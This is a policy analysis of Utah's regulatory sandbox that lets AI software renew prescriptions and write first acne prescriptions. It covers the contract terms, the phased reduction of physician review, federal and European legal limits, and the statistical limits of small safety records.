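| No-discretion rule (Germany) | Lawmakers adopt a legal provision for that kind of decision, and parliament must change the rule itself if discretion is involved | The authority decides, once the provision exists |
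| Waiver (Utah) | The AI office, the head of the relevant agency and the company sign a new or amended agreement | The office's director approves a change to the company's proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division |
| Recognition as a prescriber (H.R. 238) | A state passes a statute covering the drug, and the FDA accepts the software for the purpose | The bill sets no level of review, so any limit would come from the state or the FDA |
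| Electronic agents (United States) | The business changes its software | The business changes its software |

A statute is usually hard to widen because a majority of legislators must vote for the change in public, after opponents have had a chance to organise. However, a statute can give someone else the power to widen it. The Australian minister may extend section 495A to further parts of migration law by legislative instrument, a kind of secondary legislation that needs no new Act. In Germany, the provision that permits automation can also be a regulation instead of an Act of parliament, although a regulation cannot remove the ban on automating discretionary decisions.

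In Utah, how hard it is to change a limit on the software depends on where the limit appears in the contract. Schedule A limits the software to renewals, and Schedule C lists the drugs. Under section 12, changing either requires a written amendment signed by the parties. Schedule B, Doctronic's proposal, contains the clinical steps, the rules for escalation and the number of patients whose renewals a doctor must check. Under section 5, the office's director can amend the proposal in writing "in consultation with" the licensing division. The division had to agree to the original contract, but it does not have to agree to changes to the proposal. On the most natural reading, halving the number of cases a doctor checks could therefore require only the director's signature, while adding a drug requires several signatures.

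Section 12 also covers attachments, including the proposal, so a lawyer could argue that every change to the proposal needs a signed amendment. The specific clause about the proposal would probably prevail over this general one, since it would otherwise have no purpose. Section 6, which contains Doctronic's duties on safeguards, disclosure and reporting, also begins "Unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". The office can therefore relax those duties too, although the amended state law requires agreements to specify safeguards and reporting requirements and requires the office to conduct regular audits.

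Because the contract is easy to amend, the state can also tighten it easily. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can impose further safeguards without Doctronic's consent and end the agreement at any time for any reason. After signing the contract, the state made it harder for Doctronic to move to lighter review by requiring doctors to check 250 renewals in each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. A legislature might have taken a year to make the same correction. The state also used this flexibility to change how much data Doctronic reports, with less obvious benefit to patients. According to the office's page about the pilot, it adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement", putting core safety measures first and leaving economic and public health outcomes for later.

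People who object to a change have little formal power over it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board has only an advisory role, and the state's Department of Commerce told it that the AI office has "absolute authority to modify or cancel" the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. The office has since included a working group from the Board in its reviews of new proposals, which gives the doctors influence but not a veto.

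The Utah Legislature voted on the sandbox in 2024 and again in 2026, but it never had to vote on prescriptions. The same general power supported Doctronic's renewals and, within a year, another company's pilot for first prescriptions of acne treatments. Adding a task required a new contract rather than a new law. This is the main practical advantage of a waiver, because the state can learn from a small test before it changes the law for everyone. It also means that legislators who vote for cautious experiments in general can authorise a specific one they might have rejected.

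### Federal limits on the Utah waiver

States regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic and Utah regard prescribing as part of medical practice and therefore as something for the state to regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an article arguing that Doctronic's software meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Public Citizen quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article with a similar view, that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

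The critics have the stronger argument on the wording of the law. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* sets out the clause in which Congress protected medical practice from FDA interference. It covers a health care practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a "legally marketed device" to a patient, so it protects a doctor's choice of device only if the device is already lawfully on the market. A company that relied on the clause would also face the question of whether its software counts as the practitioner, or only the physician named on the prescription does.

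Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. A company can at least argue for that exemption while a doctor approves every renewal, but the argument becomes much weaker once the software sends renewals straight to pharmacies. Changing the review schedule in a state contract could therefore change the software's position under federal law, even if its code stayed the same.

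The FDA has not settled the matter. It told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper covers functions from health risk scores to fully autonomous actions "such as prescribing medication". This suggests that the agency thinks it could regulate prescribing software. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which would bring its approach closer to Utah's.

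But the paper is not a rule. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether its ideas would fit within the agency's existing legal powers. Some legal experts told Law360 that the FDA is choosing not to oversee AI chatbots, which lets companies avoid their obligations under federal law. If they are right, companies are relying on the current FDA leadership's restraint, and future leaders could begin enforcing the law without new legislation.

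A presidential order of December 2025 adds a smaller uncertainty by directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a uniform national policy. Quarles & Brady says Utah's approach appears to conflict with the order because it adds to the differences between states. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says a conflict is possible, but that the pilot may also fit the federal government's support for innovation. The pilot seems more likely to fit, since the order mainly targets state rules that burden AI companies and Utah has removed one. In any case, the order does not take away the states' power to regulate prescribing.

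A state waiver also applies only within that state. Doctronic may send renewals only to pharmacists licensed in Utah, and Quarles & Brady asks whether a pharmacy elsewhere could lawfully fill a prescription renewed by software, or accept its transfer. A pharmacist in a state that has not addressed the question would have no clear answer.

### Data-protection limits in Europe and the UK

In the European Union, a company or public body that copied Utah's pilot would also have to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.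 For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

Because health data gets further protection, a fully automated renewal that used it would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A national medicines regulator could not waive this requirement the way Utah's licensing division waived its own rules.

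Having a person sign whatever the software produces may not avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, software that only "recommends" renewals could count as making the decisions if doctors nearly always follow it without much thought. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

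The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 narrows the country's restriction on decisions made by software alone to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations may automate most other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender could therefore automate a credit limit decision more easily than before, but an automated prescription renewal would still need explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest.

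Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The government can make regulations, subject to parliament's approval, about which cases count as having such involvement. A minister could propose that a certain kind of quick check counts as meaningful. If parliament agreed, decisions made by software under such checks would fall outside the restriction without any amendment to the Act.

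## Prescription renewals in Utah and the move to first prescriptions

Within about a year of signing Doctronic's contract, Utah let two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, renew prescriptions with AI. It also let Nolla Health's software diagnose acne and prescribe for it, and let Expect Fitness use AI to assess patients and guide them through physical therapy. The program grew mainly by adding companies and tasks. Over the same period, the state mostly tightened Doctronic's permission, and the company may not have gained any freedom.

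### From identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a woman's prescription for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, has run out, and she asks Doctronic's website to renew it. Under the company's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, she first opens a free account. The site must then give her the company's contact details, tell her that she is dealing with AI, explain how the company will use her data and show her where to complain to the state. She cannot continue until she acknowledges all this.

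Next she verifies her identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard for online checks. This stops one person from opening several accounts to get the same drug repeatedly. Patients also confirm that they are physically in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. She photographs her pill bottle, and the software reads the label and looks up her dispensing history. If her doctor raised the dose last month and a pharmacy filled the new prescription, the lookup should reveal the change, and the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

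The most important question for her in the interview that follows is about recent tests. Too much levothyroxine can strain the heart and thin the bones even in someone who feels well, and doctors usually check for this with a blood test about once a year. The software can ask whether she has had the test, but it may have to rely on her account of the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) described Doctronic's drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet levothyroxine is on it.

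If nothing worrying comes up, the software sends the renewal to the pharmacy the patient chose, where the pharmacist can see that it came from an AI system. Doctronic also promised that a language model would check every conversation for quality and safety. This check may catch a reply that contradicts a clinical guideline, but because the model reads the same conversation, it won't catch a symptom the patient never mentioned.

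### Three phases of human review

The contract reduces doctors' oversight in phases. In Phase 1, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every one afterwards. In Phase 3, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases each quarter and examine the whole system once a year. Because the contract lasts only 12 months, the yearly review suggests that Doctronic expected the arrangement to continue.

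During the first two phases, the doctors judge the final answer and also whether the software took an accurate medication history, screened properly for drug interactions and asked good questions about symptoms. These checks matter because most renewals are appropriate, so software can reach the right answer even after a poor interview.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum scores. Read literally, it would have let the software enter Phase 2 after 250 patients even if doctors had rejected many of its decisions, unless the state intervened. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate consistent safety. The AI office also says the move requires its approval.

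Legion, a psychiatry clinic, uses AI to renew drugs for conditions such as anxiety and depression in stable patients, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. The software must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Under Legion's terms, the office says, doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

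Nolla's pilot has a lower pass mark for agreement but at first requires two doctors to approve each prescription. It also tests whether the software follows its hard stops, rules that block it from continuing with certain patients.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two doctors |
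| Score needed to advance | None stated | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review afterwards | Every case for the next 1,000 patients | Every case for the next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5 to 10% a month | A monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

### A year of changes

Doctronic's pilot went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). News reports often date its start to January 2026, when the state announced it.

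Some early coverage also described a later phase as if it had already begun. Nolan (2026) wrote in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that an AI system was prescribing with "no doctor required", although a doctor was approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce had encouraged this reading. Its press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the platform autonomous and said Doctronic would be the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

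The table below lists the main changes and the limit that each one moved.

| Date | Change | Direction | Limit affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 October 2025 | Doctronic and two state agencies sign the renewal contract | Wider | Kind of task |
| December 2025 | Renewals begin | None | None |
| Reported in January 2026 | The 250-case threshold applies to each group of drugs | Tighter | Human review |
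| 20–21 April 2026 | The medical board asks the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refuses | None | None |
| 6 May 2026 | A new law allows two one-year extensions instead of one | Wider | Duration |
| By October 2026 | Utah removes flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's list | Tighter | Risk |
| By October 2026 | Legion Health gets permission to renew psychiatric drugs | Wider | People and volume |
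| By October 2026 | August AI gets permission to renew prescriptions | Wider | People and volume |
| 5 October 2026 | Nolla Health announces permission to write first prescriptions for acne | Wider | Kind of task |
| By October 2026 | Expect Fitness gets permission to deliver physical therapy | Wider | Kind of task |
| 24 October 2026 | Doctronic's first year ends | Unclear | Duration |

None of these changes reduced human review, although the phases are meant to reduce it. Doctronic's list already included antidepressants, so Legion's permission mainly added another company and its patients, under stricter terms.

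Expect Fitness took the program beyond prescriptions. It may offer assessments, symptom screening and conservative exercises through an app. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) mentions postpartum physical therapy among the new pilots. The exercises are mild, so the harder task is probably screening, where the software has to identify patients who need an examination.

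Doctronic had looked beyond renewals from the beginning. It wrote in its proposal that the existing service "only scratches the surface" of what its assistant could do, and named managing chronic conditions and initial patient intake as other routine care that AI might handle. But the contract did not promise Doctronic any of this work if renewals went well. Utah later authorised first prescriptions under a separate contract with a different company.

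In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked members to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. It also set out four possible approaches to long-term regulation that might replace temporary waivers. AI systems could work under a physician's supervision, receive something like a physician's licence after a "digital residency" that the state monitors, go through structured clinical trials, or be monitored throughout their lives.

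### What the renewal pilot has shown

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the cases in which doctors disagreed with its software, and it rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received only two monthly reports by then and said it was too early for firm conclusions.

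The absence of reported incidents is limited evidence that the software is safe. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the safety record reflects the doctor and the software together. The contract also requires Doctronic to report only harm it becomes aware of. A patient who had a bleed after an unsuitable renewal of apixaban would go to a hospital, which might have no reason to contact Doctronic. The state would need hospital or insurance records to find such cases reliably.

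An outside team also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the software from dispensing controlled drugs. This is somewhat reassuring for honest patients, but people who want drugs they should not have are not typical users, and they have a reason to look for the same weaknesses.

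Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew and asked for more information on the rest. The figure rises to the 97% mentioned earlier if approval by either of two doctors counts. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold, and only the higher one would meet Nolla's 95%. Doctronic's software isn't necessarily worse, because the companies treat different patients and may count a request for more information differently. But whether a pilot advances could depend on which figure is used. A pass mark is only useful if the contract also specifies whose disagreement counts and whether a second doctor can overrule it.

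It is unclear how many renewals these percentages cover, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. If doctors had reviewed 200 recommendations, for example, 91% agreement would mean 18 disagreements. The contract requires Doctronic to tell the state each month how many requests its software accepted and denied, so the state should have the numbers.

There was even less evidence of benefit. The office had heard anecdotally that patients liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient. It planned to measure health and economic outcomes in later phases. If the pilot stays in Phase 1, by the end of the contract the state may know a lot about whether doctors agree with the software but little about whether patients are better off.

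### How Utah tightened Doctronic's terms

The 250-case threshold changed the most. Under the signed contract, the threshold is the first 250 patients in total, and Stanford Health Policy's summary of Michelle Mello's article describes it the same way. But Becker's Hospital Review had already reported in January that doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now confirms the stricter per-class rule and describes it as a change to the contract. Doctronic and the state may have agreed on the change before it was publicly announced, which would explain why accounts from the same months differ.

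The drug list in the contract has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to eye drops. If these are the groups the office means, doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the classes could leave Phase 1, nine times the original 250. Commonly prescribed classes would advance first. Blood-pressure drugs might reach Phase 2 within months, while the few drugs listed under men's health might stay in Phase 1 for the whole pilot.

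The new rule is less strict in one respect, because it counts prescriptions instead of patients. Someone who renews four heart drugs counts four times, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. The groups are also broad. The metabolic class includes drugs for diabetes, gout, osteoporosis and thyroid disease, so diabetes renewals could help move an osteoporosis drug into Phase 2.

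Utah also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide and butalbital. The May memorandum had proposed removing flecainide. Butalbital is a barbiturate, which the contract listed in a headache pill with acetaminophen and caffeine. Barbiturates can cause dependence, and the office had promised on its page about the pilot that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances". The original list therefore broke one of the state's public assurances, even though several clinical experts had reviewed it before launch.

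Other proposals in the memorandum would have affected more patients. The office wanted to stop the software from renewing short courses of steroids by itself and to require a physician visit at day 60 for people who take prednisone long term. People taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels, would need a recent blood test on file. The office also wanted Doctronic to drop a clause in its terms of service that limited damages for claims about renewals to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

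It is unclear how many of these proposals took effect. The office's list of changes to the contract includes only the new threshold and the two drugs. The slides for the medical board also list clearer terms on liability, better access to patient records and "clarification of process on certain drugs", without naming the drugs.

The board's complaint in April probably helped cause some of this. The memorandum cited public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards as the reason for reviewing the higher-risk drugs. The state refused to suspend the pilot, but it later adopted part of what its critics wanted. New proposals will need vetting by outside evaluators as well as review by the board's working group.

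### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health announced its authorisation on 5 October 2026 (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported in October that the software was already prescribing for some patients. Customers pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

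Writing a first prescription is a new kind of task because no clinician has already made the diagnosis. A renewal system can rely on an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, for example, but Nolla's software has to decide whether the spots on a patient's face are acne, how severe they are and which treatment is suitable.

The state compensated by restricting almost everything else. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must also block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

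A first prescription from Nolla could easily be less dangerous than a renewal from Doctronic, because an unsuitable acne cream usually causes irritated skin and a few wasted weeks, while an unsuitable blood thinner can kill. With the expansion, Utah delegated more judgement to software, but probably did not increase the worst harm that a single decision can do.

The limits are slightly looser than they appear. The office describes the pilot as covering "low-acuity" acne, but the cut-off is a score above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. That scale usually runs in whole steps from 0 (clear skin) to 4 (severe acne), so the rule admits moderate cases. Some exclusions also depend on what patients report, so a woman who does not yet know she is pregnant will pass the check.

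Accounts of how doctors review Nolla's prescriptions differ, mainly because they describe different stages. Bruce wrote of prescribing under physician oversight, which fits the opening stage, when two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, reported that Utah had let AI prescribe without a doctor. That fits the later stages, when doctors review prescriptions only after the software has sent them, although patients may never visit a doctor at any stage.

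Sources give different figures for the number of cases in the opening stage. The state's FAQ says that a pilot may apply to advance after showing good results "across hundreds of cases". Responsibility2nd (2026), in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a forum post that copies a news summary, says that two physicians will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Both could be right if patients need several prescriptions each, or if 100 patients is only the minimum. The state's account is more reliable, but Nolla is bound by the protocol attached to its contract, which takes precedence over both.

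The FAQ also promises that where a pilot includes diagnostic support, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care". This is accurate only for the first stage. Under retrospective review, a patient may have used a cream for days before a doctor looks at the case.

Nolla's pilot returns immediately to full physician review after a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, all of which must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours. The state does not have to negotiate a new agreement while patients are at risk. The safeguard still depends on somebody noticing the event, and a rash on the face may be easier to notice than slow kidney damage.

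The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also makes the pilot's terms harder to change. Unlike Doctronic's contract, it clearly requires every party to sign any amendment to Nolla's proposal, so the office's director would need the division's agreement to reduce the number of cases that doctors check.

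However, the same clause gives Nolla a say in any change that would make its proposal stricter. Doctronic must follow any other safeguards the office prescribes, while Nolla must follow those "set forth in this Agreement". So the office may find it harder to impose a new precaution on Nolla than it was to remove drugs from Doctronic's list. The office's main leverage over Nolla is its power to end the agreement.

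### Approval before renewals had run alone

Utah appears to have authorised first prescriptions before any results showed how renewal software performed without prior review. Doctronic's published results all come from Phase 1. The state's FAQ, which already covers Nolla's pilot, explains how a group of drugs can reach Phase 2 but does not state whether any has. Legion or August AI might have reached that phase first, but Utah had published no clear evidence from the later phases to support its decision on Nolla.

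One defence is that the order does not matter much, because agreement on whether to renew lisinopril is little evidence that software can recognise acne. Waiting for more renewals would therefore not have answered the main clinical question. Nolla also had to start with two doctors reviewing each prescription, while Doctronic's contract does not require a second. On this view, Utah opened a separate, closely supervised experiment rather than relaxing its requirements because of Doctronic's record.

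The defence works for the clinical question but not for the state's ability to supervise. Once doctors stop checking cases in advance, every pilot depends on companies to report harm, pharmacists to question doubtful prescriptions, and the office to audit the figures it receives. During Phase 1, a doctor can catch a mistake before these safeguards are needed. A few months of Phase 2 renewals would have tested them on a task the state understood fairly well.

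The number of pilots makes this more important. An office that supervises one company can read its monthly report closely and ask about individual cases. With five companies and dozens of applicants, it will depend more on outside evaluators and summary figures. TechTarget quoted Mello as saying that if the pilot was the camel's nose in the tent, someone should be "firmly holding the reins" when the rest of the camel appeared. Utah has since hired more people for oversight, but it has also admitted more pilots.

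Nolla's pilot fits neither the definition of scope creep nor that of planned extension. Doctronic's contract had no criterion that led to first prescriptions, so Utah was not following an existing plan. But the state made the decision openly, consulted clinicians and wrote limits suited to the new task. The move to later stages will be a better test, because doctors will then stop checking diagnoses before patients begin treatment.

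### Extensions and the end of Doctronic's first year

Doctronic's initial permission lasted until 24 October 2026, 12 months after the last party signed. It is unclear whether the state extended it. Under the contract, Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days before the permission expired, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had to answer before it expired. The office says only that any continuation is at its discretion and not automatic.

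If the permission lapsed, the software lost its power to authorise renewals, but patients might have noticed little because a doctor already approves each renewal in Phase 1. Doctronic could keep using the software to prepare cases for its doctors if it followed the ordinary telehealth rules. The company would mainly have lost the prospect of Phases 2 and 3 and the contract's protection from enforcement.

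Doctronic's contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the state's FAQ says that companies may receive two. The contract reflects Utah's statute at the time Doctronic signed, which allowed only one. The Utah Legislature has since authorised up to two extensions for any agreement, in amendments that took effect on 6 May 2026.

Doctronic does not automatically benefit from the new law, because its contract still contains the old limit. A second extension would probably require the parties to amend the contract. The pilot could then run until October 2028 instead of October 2027.

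The change could help the state collect better evidence. Doctronic's 12 months started when the parties signed, so about two had passed before the company served any patients. Under the stricter threshold, it might also need more than two years to move every group of drugs through Phase 1. Nolla's contract avoids losing months before launch because its term starts when patients can use the software.

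A drawback of a longer trial is that patients and pharmacies may come to rely on the service before the state decides whether to change the law permanently. With two extensions, Nolla's permission could last until about October 2029, and refusing the change then would mean taking the service away from them. Each extension does at least require a new decision, which gives the state an occasion to publish results and explain why the pilot should continue.

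### Other states

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in January that he hoped other states would follow Utah's lead. Some already have the legal framework to do so. According to Utah's announcement, Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes and Wyoming was preparing one. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with active programs.

A state with a sandbox can let software prescribe only if it also has the power to relax its medical licensing rules and a company persuades it to do so for a particular task. Hooper Lundy suggests that the dispute between Utah's medical board and its AI office may foreshadow similar conflicts in other states, because those states have not settled who oversees clinical AI. Some states are considering more permanent measures, such as the bills in Iowa and Idaho to license AI medical services.

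The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's pilot for AI prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, a state that wants a similar pilot therefore has to worry more about its own doctors and legislators than about federal regulators.

Such a state would also have to choose which version of Utah's approach to copy. Doctronic's original contract is public and has received the most attention, but it has no pass mark, counts 250 patients across all drug classes and lists two drugs Utah later removed. A state that copied the contract without the later corrections would repeat mistakes Utah has already found.

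## What a good record on routine cases can prove

In Utah, a company earns lighter review by building a good record under heavier review. How much the record proves depends on how many cases it contains, how doctors scored them and how closely future cases will resemble them.

### Small samples and rare harms

Suppose doctors follow 250 renewals and none causes serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in 250 cases. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 renewals is (1 − *p*)^250. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this bound well, so 1,250 renewals without serious harm give a bound of about 0.24%.

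Both bounds are high for such a common task. At a rate of 0.24%, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm 240 people. The real rate is probably much lower, but the record alone cannot show that. The last column of the table gives the chance that software that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would still produce a clean record.

| Cases, all harmless | 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
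|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 98% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

Doctors would need to follow about 30,000 renewals without finding any harm to show that the rate of harm is below one in 10,000. A pilot that pays doctors to read every case is unlikely to last that long, so a regulator that reduces review after a few hundred cases is also relying on other protections, such as a cautious drug list.

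The bound also depends on how many cases doctors check. Doctronic's contract requires them to review every case in Phase 2, but Fierce Healthcare reported that they review a 10% sample. With a 10% sample, doctors would have examined about 350 cases by the end of Phase 2 instead of 1,250, and the bound would be 0.85%.

A clean overall record is even weaker evidence of safety for small groups of patients. If 25 of the 250 patients used the software in Spanish and none were seriously harmed, that result would still be compatible with a serious harm rate of up to 11% in that group. The American College of Physicians asked for evaluations to check whether the system works worse for historically underserved patients. That check would take far more cases than Phase 1 requires.

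Agreement rates are uncertain too. If doctors agree with the software in 238 of 250 cases, the observed rate is 95.2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from roughly 92% to 97%. That score would pass a 95% threshold such as Nolla's, even though the true rate might be 92%. Legion's threshold of more than 98% is harder to pass by luck, but software with a true rate of 97% would still pass it in its first 250 cases about one time in eight. With three attempts, the chance of passing at least once would be about a third.

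### What a monthly sample finds

Suppose Doctronic's software has reached Phase 3 and handles 1,000 renewals a month, of which an average of one is harmful. Doctors read a random 50 each month, the minimum under the contract. Each month's sample has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of including a harmful renewal. After a year, doctors have read 600 cases, and the chance that they have seen at least one harmful renewal is about 45%. By then the software has made about 12 of them. It would take five years to reach a 95% chance, and the doctor would still have to recognise that the renewal was harmful.

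Random samples are much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If 5% of renewals contained an error, a sample of 50 would include at least one about 92% of the time.

Doctors could find more serious errors in the same number of cases if they chose the cases by risk. In the earlier example of 100,000 renewals, blood thinners made up 5% of the renewals but 80% of the serious errors. A random 5% sample would contain about 5% of the serious errors, while a blood thinner sample of the same size would contain 80%. But doctors who reviewed only blood thinners would learn nothing about the other drugs, so they would also need to review some random cases.

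### Agreement and correctness

A doctor and the software can agree and both be wrong, so their rate of agreement does not measure correctness. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have kidney damage that should rule out renewal but shows up only in a blood test, and neither the software nor the reviewing doctor has the result. If both approve all 1,000 renewals, they agree on every case even though 2% of the renewals are wrong.

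Doctronic's 97% agreement rate is a weak test of whether the AI missed relevant information, because the doctors judged renewals "based on the information the AI had gathered", in Fierce Healthcare's words. The safeguard of passing difficult cases to a doctor also depends on what the AI has gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

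The 97% figure lets either doctor's approval count, which also makes errors harder to find. If each doctor would independently object to a bad renewal 80% of the time, both would object only 64% of the time. The second opinion corrects some needless objections, so the better rule depends on whether it is worse to miss a bad renewal or to object to a good one.

Agreement is also easy to reach when the answer is usually yes. Fierce Healthcare's percentages imply that the first reviewer agreed with Doctronic's software on about 85% of requests, counting both renewals and refusals. Software that approved every request would have agreed with the same doctors about 74% of the time. A regulator therefore learns more from separate agreement rates for the cases doctors would approve and the cases they would refuse.

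Doctors are an imperfect standard. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an AI system called Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of primary care cases, compared with 57% for physicians. A system that matched the reference every time would have agreed with those physicians only 57% of the time. Doctors probably do better on renewals, most of which are easier than diagnosis, but low agreement can still mean that the software is better than the doctor.

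K Health's urgent-care software seems to be an example. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of 461 visits in which the software and the clinicians agreed only 56.8% of the time. Expert judges rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%.

To measure correctness, someone has to find out what happened to the patients, or give independent experts the full medical record and ask them what the right decision was. Either method costs more than asking a company's doctor whether the software's answer looks reasonable.

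### Which cases enter the record

Software that passes hard cases to doctors keeps the easy ones, so its record is better than it would be on all cases. That record is a good reason to let the software decide easy cases, but it doesn't show how the software would handle hard ones.

This problem arises in practice when a company changes which requests its software refers to a person. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after doctors called many of its refusals overly cautious. Suppose the software approves 720 of 1,000 requests and gets four wrong. The company then tunes it to approve another 90, which are harder, and it gets 5% of those wrong. Approvals rise by only an eighth, but errors roughly double. The earlier record could not have been used to predict this increase, because it contained none of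 the 90 harder cases.

Journalists obtained Doctronic's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter, from January to September 2026. In the company's early results, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, but that figure probably leaves out people who failed the identity check, wanted a drug that was not on the list or gave up partway. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 required in each class of drugs, at most two classes could have reached that number by September.

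The same figures include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed nearly 600 renewals, that is about 2% (95% interval roughly 1 to 4%). In a later phase, these renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy, though a doctor's objection doesn't mean that a patient would have been harmed.

Patients also choose whether to use the service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged an "unknown self-selection bias in users" in its May memorandum. People who photograph a pill bottle and type answers into a website may be more organised than average, and so better at reporting their symptoms. They may also lack a regular doctor, and people without one are more likely to have an undiscovered problem. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. If an insurer later made the software its standard way to renew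 prescriptions, many people who would never have chosen it would start using it.

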